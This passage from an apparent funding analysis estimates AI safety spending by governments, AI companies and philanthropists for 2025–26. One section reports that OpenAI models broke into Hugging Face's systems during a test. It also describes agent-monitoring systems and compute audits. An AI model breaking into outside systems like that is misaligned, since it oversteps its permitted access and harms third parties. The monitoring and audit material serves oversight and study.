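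ARIA has since shifted part of the programme towards cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises a 2026 competition with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds defences checked by AI, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that tries to break them. The programme's advertised total is still £59 million.

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the Alignment Project's first 60 grants went to teams in eight countries, chosen from more than 800 applications. The £27 million is the amount awarded rather than spent, and comes to £13.5 million a year if the projects last two years on average.

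Very little of the Alignment Project's £27 million should be added to the institute's £66 million budget in a government total. Companies and philanthropists supplied part of the money, and the institute probably paid its share out of that budget. The table for 2025–26 therefore lists the project but adds nothing for it. If the institute's contribution were in addition to its budget, the total would rise by at most $18 million.

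### Other countries

No other government's safety institute has a budget close to Britain's. The amounts below come mainly from the 2026 dataset of the field's history, which lists each programme's funding as a single sum converted to dollars.

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The dataset lists $10 million for it in 2024, and the table repeats that figure for 2025 as an assumption. The National Science Foundation's $20 million programme covered 2023 and 2024, so it adds no new money in 2025, although researchers were probably still spending their awards.

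Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or $36.5 million. Australia announced an institute in late 2025, with A$29.9 million ($19.7 million). The table spreads the Australian money over four years, the usual span of Australian budget plans. This puts the 2025 figure on the high side, because the institute had hardly started that year.

The European Union's spending is the hardest to estimate. The dataset lists $9.8 million for the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for large AI models. That amount matches a tender for outside technical help with AI safety. It doesn't cover the office's own staff, and the cost of the whole office would be much higher. The table assumes the contracts last three years.

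Japan and Singapore also have institutes, but the dataset has no funding figures for either. Japan's is part of a public information technology agency and Singapore's is part of a university research centre, so their costs are hard to separate from those of their parent organisations. The total below is therefore somewhat too low.

### The total for 2025–26

The table shows each programme's headline sum next to its yearly figure.

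| Programme | Headline sum | Stage of the yearly figure | How it was annualised | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $322M (£240M) | Budgeted | Official figure for the year, £66M | $88.4M |
| UK Safeguarded AI | $79M (£59M) | Spent | Audited accounts, £14.6M | $19.5M |
| UK Alignment Project | $36M (£27M) | Awarded | Left out to avoid double counting | $0 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10M | Budgeted | 2024 amount repeated | $10.0M |
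| US National Science Foundation | $20M | Awarded | Budget covered 2023 and 2024 | $0 |
| Canada's institute | $36.5M | Budgeted | Divided by five years | $7.3M |
| Australia's institute | $19.7M | Budgeted | Divided by four years, assumed | $4.9M |
| EU AI Office, outside help | $9.8M | Budgeted | Divided by three years, assumed | $3.3M |
| **Total** | **$533M** | | | **$133M** |

Britain accounts for 81% of the $133 million, and its AI Security Institute alone accounts for two-thirds of the total. If the Australian and EU sums were each spent in a single year, the total would rise by $21 million. If the institute underspent by 17%, the total would fall by $15 million.

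Adding the headline sums as if they were annual gives $533 million, four times the correct figure. Most of the error comes from the AI Security Institute, whose headline sum covers four years that don't include 2025–26. Safeguarded AI accounts for another $60 million of the error and the Alignment Project for $36 million.

Counting multi-year funding in full in the year it is announced also gives the wrong trend in yearly totals. Canada's $36.5 million would appear only in 2024, although its institute has money until the end of the decade. Britain's £240 million would appear only in 2025, when the government announced it, and its institute would then seem to receive nothing until the extra £120 million in October 2026.

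### What the institutes do with the money

The $133 million is a broad total because it counts everything these institutes do. Kyle (2025) explained the change of name in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, listing AI's possible use in chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A narrow count would include the work on weapons and the most serious cyber-attacks, since these could cause catastrophes, but leave out the work on fraud and child sexual abuse.

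Institutes also write technical standards, advise ministers and build tools that other organisations use. Britain's institute publishes Inspect, free software for testing AI models. By early 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had just over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). Its budget is roughly £600,000 per technical employee, far more than a government researcher earns, so much of the money must pay for computing, grants and other staff. An estimate based on salaries alone would need an unusually high multiplier to match this budget.

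The table leaves out Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened in July 2025 and serves researchers in many fields. An analyst could add the value of the computing time that safety researchers use, but not the cost of the whole machine.

To get a narrow total, the analyst has to decide how much of the institutes' $114 million to include. Safeguarded AI was mostly research on controlling advanced systems in 2025–26, so its full $19.5 million can stay. The shares below are examples:

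| Share of the institutes' budgets counted | Total for 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| 25% | $48M |
| 50% | $76M |
| 75% | $105M |
| 100%, broad scope | $133M |

An analyst who counts only research on AI systems that escape human control might use a share near 25%. Including catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, would justify a share closer to 75%. Half is a reasonable working figure, which makes the narrow total about $76 million. This total is much less reliable than the broad one, because raising the share from 25% to 75% adds $57 million, and the choice of share depends entirely on a judgement about what the institutes' staff work on.

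A broad total can also grow without any new research on AI safety. The two-day UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023 cost DSIT £27.7 million in that financial year, according to DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The summit was important for international policy, so a broad count could include it. Including it would add more than half to the £50 million that the taskforce and institute may have spent that year.

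The security part of the October 2026 package raises the same question on a larger scale:

| Item announced by the UK government | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120M |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165M |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70M |
| National Cyber Shield | £60M |
| **Total** | **£415M** |

These four items add up to $556 million, about as much as Manifund's 2025 total for all the private funders on its list. But most of the money pays for using AI to defend against other dangers. The biosecurity money, for example, includes £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing treatments and vaccines, which would be useful even if AI made no pathogen more dangerous. A broad estimate of AI safety spending could include the parts aimed at threats from AI itself, but including all of it would also count other national security spending that involves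 AI.

HM Treasury also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to give a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in free use of their AI models, in addition to £100 million in public money. The companies' contribution doesn't belong in the government total because it isn't public money and its value is based on prices the companies set themselves.

### Whether governments overtook philanthropy

According to the 2026 dataset of the field's history, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The government programmes it lists total $339 million over all years. Two British entries make up $233 million of that, with $159 million for the taskforce and the Alignment Project and $74 million for Safeguarded AI. Both match the full headline sums, £127 million and £59 million, converted at about $1.25 to the pound.

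By the dataset's figures, governments had overtaken Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, but not philanthropy as a whole. The dataset lists $339 million from governments and $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy. Subtracting government and company money from its $764 million total leaves about $415 million from all philanthropic funders.

The claim could still be true of the yearly amounts. For 2023, it depends almost entirely on the taskforce, since the institutes in Canada, Australia and the US did not yet have their money. If the taskforce's £100 million ($134 million) is counted in full that year, it exceeds the $80 million from Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF. If it is spread over several years, government funding for 2023 is no longer larger.

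The next table gives a range for governments, depending on whether the £100 million lasted five years or two. For the National Science Foundation's programme, it includes only the $15 million that came from the government. For private funders in 2024, the lower figure uses the overview's count of Open Philanthropy's grants, and the higher figure uses Open Philanthropy's own total of $168 million.

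| Year | Governments, annualised | Private funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $34M to $75M | $80M |
| 2024 | $47M to $88M | $88M to $193M |
| 2025 | $133M | $566M |

Governments came closest to matching private funders in 2024. They gave as much that year if the British money lasted two years and the overview counted all private grants. But the overview's count was probably far too low, for the same reasons that Coefficient's later figure was so much higher. The comparison also favours governments in both 2023 and 2024, because it includes everything the institutes did but only the private grants that fit the overview's narrow scope.

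For 2025 the claim is clearly wrong. Both figures for that year have a broad scope, and governments supplied less than a quarter as much as the private funders on Manifund's list. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million, more than two and a half times the government total. Removing every possible overlap from the private list would still leave its total more than three times the government total. Even the mistaken government figure of $533 million, which counts every headline amount as a yearly sum, is less than the list's $566 million.

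The dataset overstates British spending by counting all of Safeguarded AI's £59 million, although ARIA had spent only £16.9 million on the whole research area by March 2026. It also omits the AI Security Institute's £66 million budget for 2025–26. Correcting both errors would move money from the early years to the later ones, so public funding would grow steadily instead of jumping in 2023. The government figure for 2025 would rise but remain far below private giving, which grew sharply that year.

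## What AI companies spend on safety internally

Most of the totals so far either leave out AI companies' own safety teams or add a rough guess for them. A 2023 estimate put spending on these teams at $32 million a year across four companies. Figures Anthropic published in 2026 suggest that it alone now spends about $0.4 billion to $2.4 billion a year, mostly on computing. Part of the difference is growth, but the older method also missed most computing costs. Both estimates exclude company grants to outside researchers.

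### The staff-cost estimate from 2023

The $32 million comes from the same overview of the field's funding as the $111 million total for 2024. It estimates what the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the small London startup Conjecture would cost if they were nonprofits. The estimate uses a multiplier of two and has a range of $19 million to $54 million.

The multiplier is a rule of thumb. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions typically add about 30% to an employee's salary. The author looked at the tax returns of two nonprofits to see how much the other costs add. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times.

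With a multiplier of two, $32 million implies about $16 million in pay. Other multipliers give quite different results for the same staff:

| Multiplier | What it reflects | Cost of the four teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Pay, taxes and benefits only | $21M |
| 1.6 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $26M |
| 2.0 | The overview's rule of thumb | $32M |
| 3.3 | Redwood Research | $53M |

Neither nonprofit is a good guide to costs at a company that trains large AI models. Suppose a safety researcher earns $500,000. A multiplier of two allows another $500,000 for all other costs. If the researcher runs 100 chips all year at $2 an hour each, computing costs $1.75 million, which brings the multiplier to 4.5 before taxes, benefits or office space.

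The overview's author thought this probably made his estimate too low. A higher multiplier wouldn't fully correct it, because the amount of computing a researcher needs has little to do with their pay. A researcher who writes about policy may need only a laptop, while a colleague on the same salary may need thousands of chips to test a new training method. An estimate for a large AI company therefore has to count staff and computing separately.

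### What became of OpenAI's pledge

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

The pledge had no dollar figure. If OpenAI had secured $1 billion of computing, 20% would have been worth $200 million, or $50 million a year over four years, which is more than the overview's estimate for all four companies. If it had secured $5 billion, the pledge would have been worth $250 million a year.

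In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team that was meant to use the computing power, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that it never received anything close to the promised share.

In the terms used for grants, OpenAI's pledge was a commitment with no published disbursements, so it doesn't justify adding $50 million or $250 million a year to the totals for 2023 and 2024. The safety researchers OpenAI employed in those years still belong in a staff-cost estimate, along with whatever computing they used.

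### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, measures how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic chose to measure computing power partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

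From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate because it excludes work that improves both a model's abilities and its safety, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

The figure also leaves out the computing for safety classifiers, the programs that check what users and models are doing and block dangerous requests. Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so the share of computing is a poor guide to the company's overall effort.

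Anthropic gave a higher figure for safety's share, about 12%, in the part of its research and development that AI carries out. Applying this figure to all research computing would wrongly double the 6% estimate. The higher figure suggests the overall share could change as AI takes over more of the work. For example, if AI-run research used a quarter of the research computing, safety would have to take up only 4% of the rest for the overall share to be 6%.

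These measurements are prototypes, and companies have no common method for producing them. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data so they can monitor such figures. It also expects the numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow development.

### What the share-sale filing adds

To turn 6% into dollars, an analyst needs to know what Anthropic spends on research computing. The best starting point is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October to sell shares to the public. Its cover gives the company's legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but this doesn't commit the company to any particular safety budget.

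EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) summarises the filing's main financial figures for the first half of 2026:

| Six months to 30 June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16B | $16.29B |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33B | $8.95B |

The summary gives no separate amount for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the company, does not include a safety budget among its ten main points either. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company to investors.

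The $8.95 billion covers every use of computing, including serving customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research, customers and internal use. An analyst therefore has to estimate the research share before applying the 6%.

Gan calculates that at least 73% of one frontier company's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. The company is probably Anthropic, since he uses its filing elsewhere in the paper. The 73% isn't necessarily all research, because it could include free users, idle chips and staff using AI for office work.

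### From 6% to dollars

The calculation for computing has three inputs:

**Safety computing = yearly compute cost × share used for research × safety share of research computing**

Doubling the first-half expense gives a yearly compute cost of $17.9 billion. With 73% for research and 6% of that for safety, the result is:

**$17.9 billion × 73% × 6% = about $780 million a year**

The next table adds staff costs and gives a range. The staff numbers and pay are assumptions. The staff multiplier of 1.5 covers taxes, benefits, offices and travel, but not computing.

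| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly compute cost | $17.9B | $17.9B | $26.5B |
| Share used for research | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| Safety share of research computing | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| **Safety computing** | **$0.36B** | **$0.78B** | **$1.69B** |
| Safety staff | 100 | 250 | 500 |
| Average pay | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Staff cost, with multiplier of 1.5** | **$0.06B** | **$0.23B** | **$0.75B** |
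| **Total** | **$0.42B** | **$1.01B** | **$2.44B** |

The lowest and highest totals are unlikely, because each requires every input to be off in the same direction. But even the lowest total is 13 times the overview's figure for four companies in 2023.

The middle column annualizes spending from the first half of 2026, so it probably understates spending for the calendar year. Anthropic's compute expense almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If it kept growing at that pace, compute would cost $17.5 billion in the second half of 2026 and $26.5 billion for the whole year, the figure in the high column. Revenue was still rising, since Mowshowitz puts it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter, more than in the entire first half.

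The safety share is less certain because it is based on one week but applied to a whole year. If Anthropic began a large training run in August, total research computing would rise and the safety share would fall, even if the safety researchers used as much computing as before. A share of 4% would reduce the middle estimate for computing to about $520 million, and 8% would raise it to $1.04 billion.

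Work that serves both safety and capability could affect the estimate even more. If it takes up 10% of Anthropic's research computing, counting half of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 11% and add about $650 million to the middle estimate. Anthropic's strict definition excludes all of this work, which is appropriate for a narrow total, but a broad total should probably include some of it.

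The calculation also assumes that an hour of safety computing costs as much as any other hour. Safety's 6% of the hours could be a smaller share of the cost if safety researchers mostly use older chips while the newest ones train the next model, or a larger share if their experiments require the newest models and hardware.

The staff cost is the least well supported part of the estimate, but it affects the total less. Anthropic's revenue and its operating loss of $693 million imply operating costs of about $17.0 billion for the half-year. Subtracting compute and infrastructure leaves $8.0 billion, or about $16 billion a year, for staff and other costs. Even the high staff figure of $750 million would be less than 5% of that, so it isn't implausible.

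Doubling staff pay would greatly underestimate total spending here. In the middle estimate, the 250 staff earn $150 million, and doubling that gives $300 million, less than a third of the $1.01 billion total. Reaching the total would take a multiplier of almost seven. In the low estimate it would take about ten, because the staff are fewer and paid less but still use a lot of computing.

Two other sources use similar shares for safety computing to illustrate an argument. Gan's model starts from a company that uses 5% of all its computing for safety research, which would be about $890 million at Anthropic's yearly rate. A proposal for compute accounts, described below, uses 4% in an example, or about $720 million. Both amounts are close to the $780 million from Anthropic's own figure, but they are weak support for it because neither share was measured.

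Applying the 6% to all of Anthropic's computing, including what its customers use, would overstate spending on safety computing as $1.07 billion instead of $780 million. Applying it to future contracts would be a much larger error. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and 6% of the research share of that is $35 billion, which the company would spend over many years, if at all.

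### Comparing the estimate with grants

The same method gives a rough figure for 2025. If Anthropic's compute costs grew steadily from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, it spent about $6.9 billion on compute in 2025. If the research and safety shares were the same as in July 2026, about $300 million of that went to safety. That is more than twice the $133 million from governments in 2025–26 and about half of the $566 million from the private funders on Manifund's list.

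This comparison is much weaker than the estimate for 2026, because nobody outside the company knows whether it used 6% of its research computing for safety in 2025. The method also makes estimated safety spending grow exactly as fast as the company's compute bill. If the safety teams' use of computing grew more slowly, the real share was higher in 2025 and safety spending has grown more slowly than this estimate suggests.

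A dollar that a company spends on computing may also buy less safety research than a dollar of grants. Safety researchers at Anthropic can run expensive experiments because the company already has the chips. A nonprofit with $1 billion would probably hire many more people and buy less computing. The overview's method comes closer to the cost of replacing a company team with a nonprofit, while the compute method estimates what the company spends.

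Actual cost is the better measure for a spending total, just as a university grant counts in full even if another laboratory could do the work more cheaply. But the resulting estimate should be listed separately from grants. Adding $1 billion from Anthropic to the $1.85 billion expected from private funders in 2026 would raise that total by more than half, and the added amount would be based on one week of data and a guess about staff.

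### Safety monitoring at OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work after its models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers and that it would not charge customers for it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

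A reader could easily mistake this for a promise to spend 20% of all OpenAI's computing on safety, like the one in 2023. The cost depends on how much of the company's work the system covers:

**Monitoring cost = computing cost of the monitored work × 20%**

The next table uses $10 billion of yearly computing as a round number. It is not an estimate of what OpenAI spends.

| Share of computing that is monitored | Monitoring cost |
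|---|---|
| 5% | $100M |
| 25% | $500M |
| 100% | $2B |

OpenAI applies the system only to its riskiest work, so one of the lower figures per $10 billion of its spending is more likely. Even $100 million would be a large item in most of the totals so far.

There is a reasonable case for including monitoring costs. The system exists to prevent harm, and OpenAI pays for computing that it could otherwise use to train models or serve customers. The government totals include what public institutes spend on testing models, so leaving out similar work at companies would overstate governments' share of spending.

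On the other hand, monitoring is part of the cost of running a dangerous system. An airline doesn't count maintaining its own planes as air safety research. If OpenAI doubled its risky work and monitored all of it, its monitoring costs would double too. A safety spending total that included those costs would rise, even though the danger might have risen just as much.

Monitoring also helps other companies less than published research does. A published method for detecting deception can help every AI company, while the computing power OpenAI uses to check its own agents mainly protects OpenAI and the people its agents might harm. Some of what OpenAI learns may still be useful to others if it publishes the results.

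Monitoring is best left out of a narrow total and listed separately in a broad one. The cost of designing and testing the monitoring system belongs in either total, because that work is safety research.

Anthropic has similar running costs, which its 6% figure excludes. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 the company's real-time monitoring checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which staff read around 50. If this monitoring and the company's other safety classifiers used 4% of its computing, a share chosen only as an example, they would cost about $720 million a year, and including them would nearly double the middle estimate for safety computing.

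OpenAI's other response to the break-in was to stop one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. This response is even harder to price. OpenAI may have lost a lot of progress or revenue because of the delay, but those losses aren't spending. It also kept using its computing for smaller training jobs and for tests of its safeguards. Only the tests and other safety work from that period belong in a total.

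### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Estimates for the other large developers have to start with how much computing each one uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating this from outside the companies for Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as well as for OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimates cover the computing each developer uses for research and for running its models, including on chips it rents from other companies.

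Estimating a safety budget from there takes two more steps. The analyst first has to put a price on the computing, which is difficult for Google because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay itself the market rate for them. The analyst then has to choose what share of the computing to count as safety, and that choice largely determines the estimate. For every $10 billion of research computing, a 1% share gives $100 million and a 6% share gives $600 million.

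Anthropic's 6% is a poor guide to the share at other companies. Anthropic's emphasis on safety suggests that its share is higher than theirs, but its definition is strict, and another company might report a higher share by counting work that Anthropic leaves out. Company accounts are little help, because Google and Meta are so large that a safety team costing a few hundred million dollars would barely show.

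A total for the whole industry would therefore be mostly guesswork, but there is better evidence for a minimum. If Anthropic alone spends at least $420 million a year, the industry spends at least that much, and any 2026 total that still uses $32 million for company teams is far too low.

### Why published papers are a poor guide

Companies publish so little about their budgets that their research output might be used as a rough substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the share of safety research in what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published. *safety blogs* describes the method and covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. The author used a Google AI model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a trend for each company.

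The clearest result was a steady fall in Anthropic's share. The author pointed out that the real share might not have changed, because the teams that build Anthropic's products may simply have started to publish more. The fall therefore does not necessarily mean that Anthropic was spending a smaller part of its budget on safety, or less money overall.

The larger problem is that papers differ enormously in cost. Suppose a company publishes five safety papers that cost $2 million each and five papers about new models that cost $200 million each. Half of its papers are about safety, but they account for about 1% of the $1.01 billion it spent. If the company then stops publishing about its new models to keep its methods secret, all of its published papers will be about safety, even if its spending doesn't change.

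Secrecy probably makes safety look like a larger share of companies' work than it is, since companies have more reason to hide a better training method than a new safety test. The title of a paper on making models follow instructions may not show whether the work is about safety, a better product or both. The counts for DeepMind and the other two companies also aren't directly comparable, because a blog post can announce a product, while a paper usually reports research.

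### Audited compute accounts

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish accounts of how they use their computing, checked by an independent auditor. The proposal aims to slow the development of more capable AI, but the accounts would also provide much better data for estimating safety budgets.

The process has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the hours used, the type of chip and the person responsible.
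2. It converts the hours to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using both AI and human reviewers.
3. It publishes the share of computing in each category, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks the results.

The company would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects it had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be selected. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the accounts first in the safety framework that California requires from large AI developers, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

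Their example of a published account looks like this. The last column applies it to Anthropic's yearly compute cost of $17.9 billion, purely as an illustration:

| Use of computing | Share | At $17.9B a year |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | $11.4B |
| Serving customers | 19% | $3.4B |
| Idle chips | 7% | $1.3B |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | $0.7B |
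| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | $0.7B |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | $0.4B |

With an account like this, an analyst wouldn't have to guess the research share or estimate a year's spending from one week. The account would also separate safety research from running costs such as classifiers. In this example, research that doesn't improve capabilities makes up 5.9% of all research computing, almost the same as Anthropic's 6%.

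The proposal could also change the figures it measures, because companies would slow AI development by moving computing from capabilities research to other uses. In one example, the share for research that doesn't improve capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. At Anthropic's yearly rate of spending, that would be an increase from about $0.7 billion to $2.0 billion, although the company's total spending would stay the same.

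### Separating safety from capability

The hardest part is deciding which category a project belongs in. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. In their blog post about the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) acknowledged that a precise definition was hard to give and that many cases were borderline. They were "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan.

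In a companion proposal, *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain why they would rather count too much as capabilities research than too little. They want a rule that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid a limit, for example by calling a new training method "safety research". They also think the boundaries are too fuzzy for any rule to identify exactly which projects improve capabilities.

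That bias makes sense for a limit on capabilities research, but it understates safety spending. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a method that makes its models both more honest and more useful. The proposed rules would count all of it as capabilities research. A funding analyst with a broad definition of safety might count half of it as safety spending, and one with a narrow definition might look at why the company did the work before deciding.

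Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little computing as negligible, which suits their purpose because such work can't use up much of a limit on computing. But much safety research needs little computing, and its main cost is people. Even perfect compute accounts would leave out salaries, benefits and other staff costs, which together make up more than a fifth of the middle estimate for Anthropic. Analysts would still need companies to publish the size and cost of their safety teams.

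Accuracy is another difficulty. Dean and Larsen believe that extra checks could limit the error in the accounts to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, the error is small compared with the 64% that goes to capabilities research in their example, but larger than the 4% that goes to other research. If computing costs $17.9 billion a year, the error could be up to $1.1 billion, while the safety research costs about $0.7 billion. An audit could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a limit on capabilities research but not to measure a safety budget.

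Gan similarly concludes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but have a much harder time telling whether the training is for safety or capability. That requires looking at the project itself, which companies have commercial reasons to keep secret.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access to internal information and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

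An audit of safety spending would probably face similar restrictions. The auditor could confirm that a company's safety share was 6%, but might not be able to publish the list of projects included. Funding analysts would have a more reliable figure than Anthropic's current one, but they couldn't check which projects counted as safety or adjust the figure to a different scope.

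## Philanthropy in 2025 and 2026

Private grants are better documented than company budgets, but the latest totals are still based partly on job adverts, targets and guesses. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $566 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Counting the same funders in the same way for both years, giving rose by about 80% from 2024 to 2025. The rise appears fivefold if the 2025 total is compared with the $111 million counted for 2024, but those two figures were not compiled on the same basis.

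### The 2025 figures

The grades in the table show what each figure is based on. "Good" means a list of actual grants or an announced set of awards, "fair" means the funder's own total or plan, and "poor" means an outside estimate, a ceiling, or a target the funder has withdrawn.

| Funder | 2025 | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | Public grant lists of two funds | Good |
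| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | Statement by a staff member | Fair |
| SFF | $35M | Published recommendations | Good |
| Macroscopic | $30M | Entry in a forum encyclopedia | Poor |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | Manifund's estimate | Poor |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | Announced awards to 27 projects | Good |
| Manifund and the LTFF | $7M | Public grant records | Good |
| **Total** | **$566M** | | |

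The figures graded "good" make up 81% of the total, but a good record of grants can still include work outside AI safety. SFF's $35 million is everything it recommended that year, and applying the two-thirds share used for the 2024 total would reduce it to $23 million. Manifund uses $60 million for Longview, because the figure of over $75 million in a later job advert covers all of Longview's causes.

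The column also omits some funding. The Astralis Foundation, which pools donations for AI safety work in Europe and Asia, has no 2025 figure, although it deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The Future of Life Institute's eight 2025 grants, worth $7.1 million, appear in Manifund's notes but not in the table. Adding both would raise the total by 7% at most.

### The 2026 figures

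| Funder | 2026, expected | Basis | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000M | Staff forecast, later backed by a progress report | Fair |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250M | Guess from $130M of grants being finalised | Poor |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200M | Target on a deleted web page | Poor |
| Macroscopic | $100M | Upper limit for all its causes | Poor |
| Astralis Foundation | $100M | Plan in a job advert | Fair |
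| SFF | $64M | Published recommendations | Good |
| Lightcone Commons | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round | Fair |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40M | Private communications | Poor |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20M | Manifund's estimate | Poor |
| Four smaller funders | $33M | Part-year records and plans | Fair |
| **Total** | **$1,852M** | | |

Only 3% of this total has a good basis, and a third has a poor one. The summer version of the Bulletin had nearly the same total, about $1.8 billion, but a very different breakdown. It included $350 million for Longview, $30 million for SFF and $20 million for Lightcone Commons, but not Astralis. The total barely changed because the cut to Longview's figure roughly cancelled out the additions elsewhere.

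Longview's $350 million came from a running total on its website of money directed to reducing AI risk. The total was $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026, and Manifund doubled the increase to cover the full year:

**($266M − $89M) × 2 = $354M**

Doubling assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, which is unlikely if a single very large gift came in the spring. The website may also have added some older gifts late. The $200 million in the November version is a target from Longview's hiring materials. If the running total is right, Longview had directed $177 million by June, so it will probably exceed the target.

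The $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation has much weaker support. It is about double the $130 million of grants that the summer version described as already made. The foundation had said only that it was working to finalise those grants, and by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Its goal of investing more than $1 billion over a year covers all its programmes and includes approved agreements that it has not yet paid.

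The grants that the OpenAI Foundation has described in detail are for purposes other than AI safety. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The $130 million is for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so a narrow count of AI safety funding would include only part of it.

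Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, but that total also covers animal welfare and work on reason and democracy. Astralis had mobilised more than $60 million by August. Manifund gives two figures for the Tactical Opportunities Fund, $40 million in the Bulletin and $25 million in its Trace database.

### Where Coefficient's $1 billion comes from

Manifund took the $1 billion figure from a recruitment post by Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's grantmaking on AI governance. In the post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected to move roughly that much to AI work from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, plus money from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient advises.

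The forecast differed sharply from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published two months earlier in March, which warned that the funder's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Its grantmakers could expand existing organisations or help start new ones, and starting new ones initially takes more work per dollar granted.

By September, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and training. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Part of the increase came from faster decisions. Most grants now need approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute he founded.

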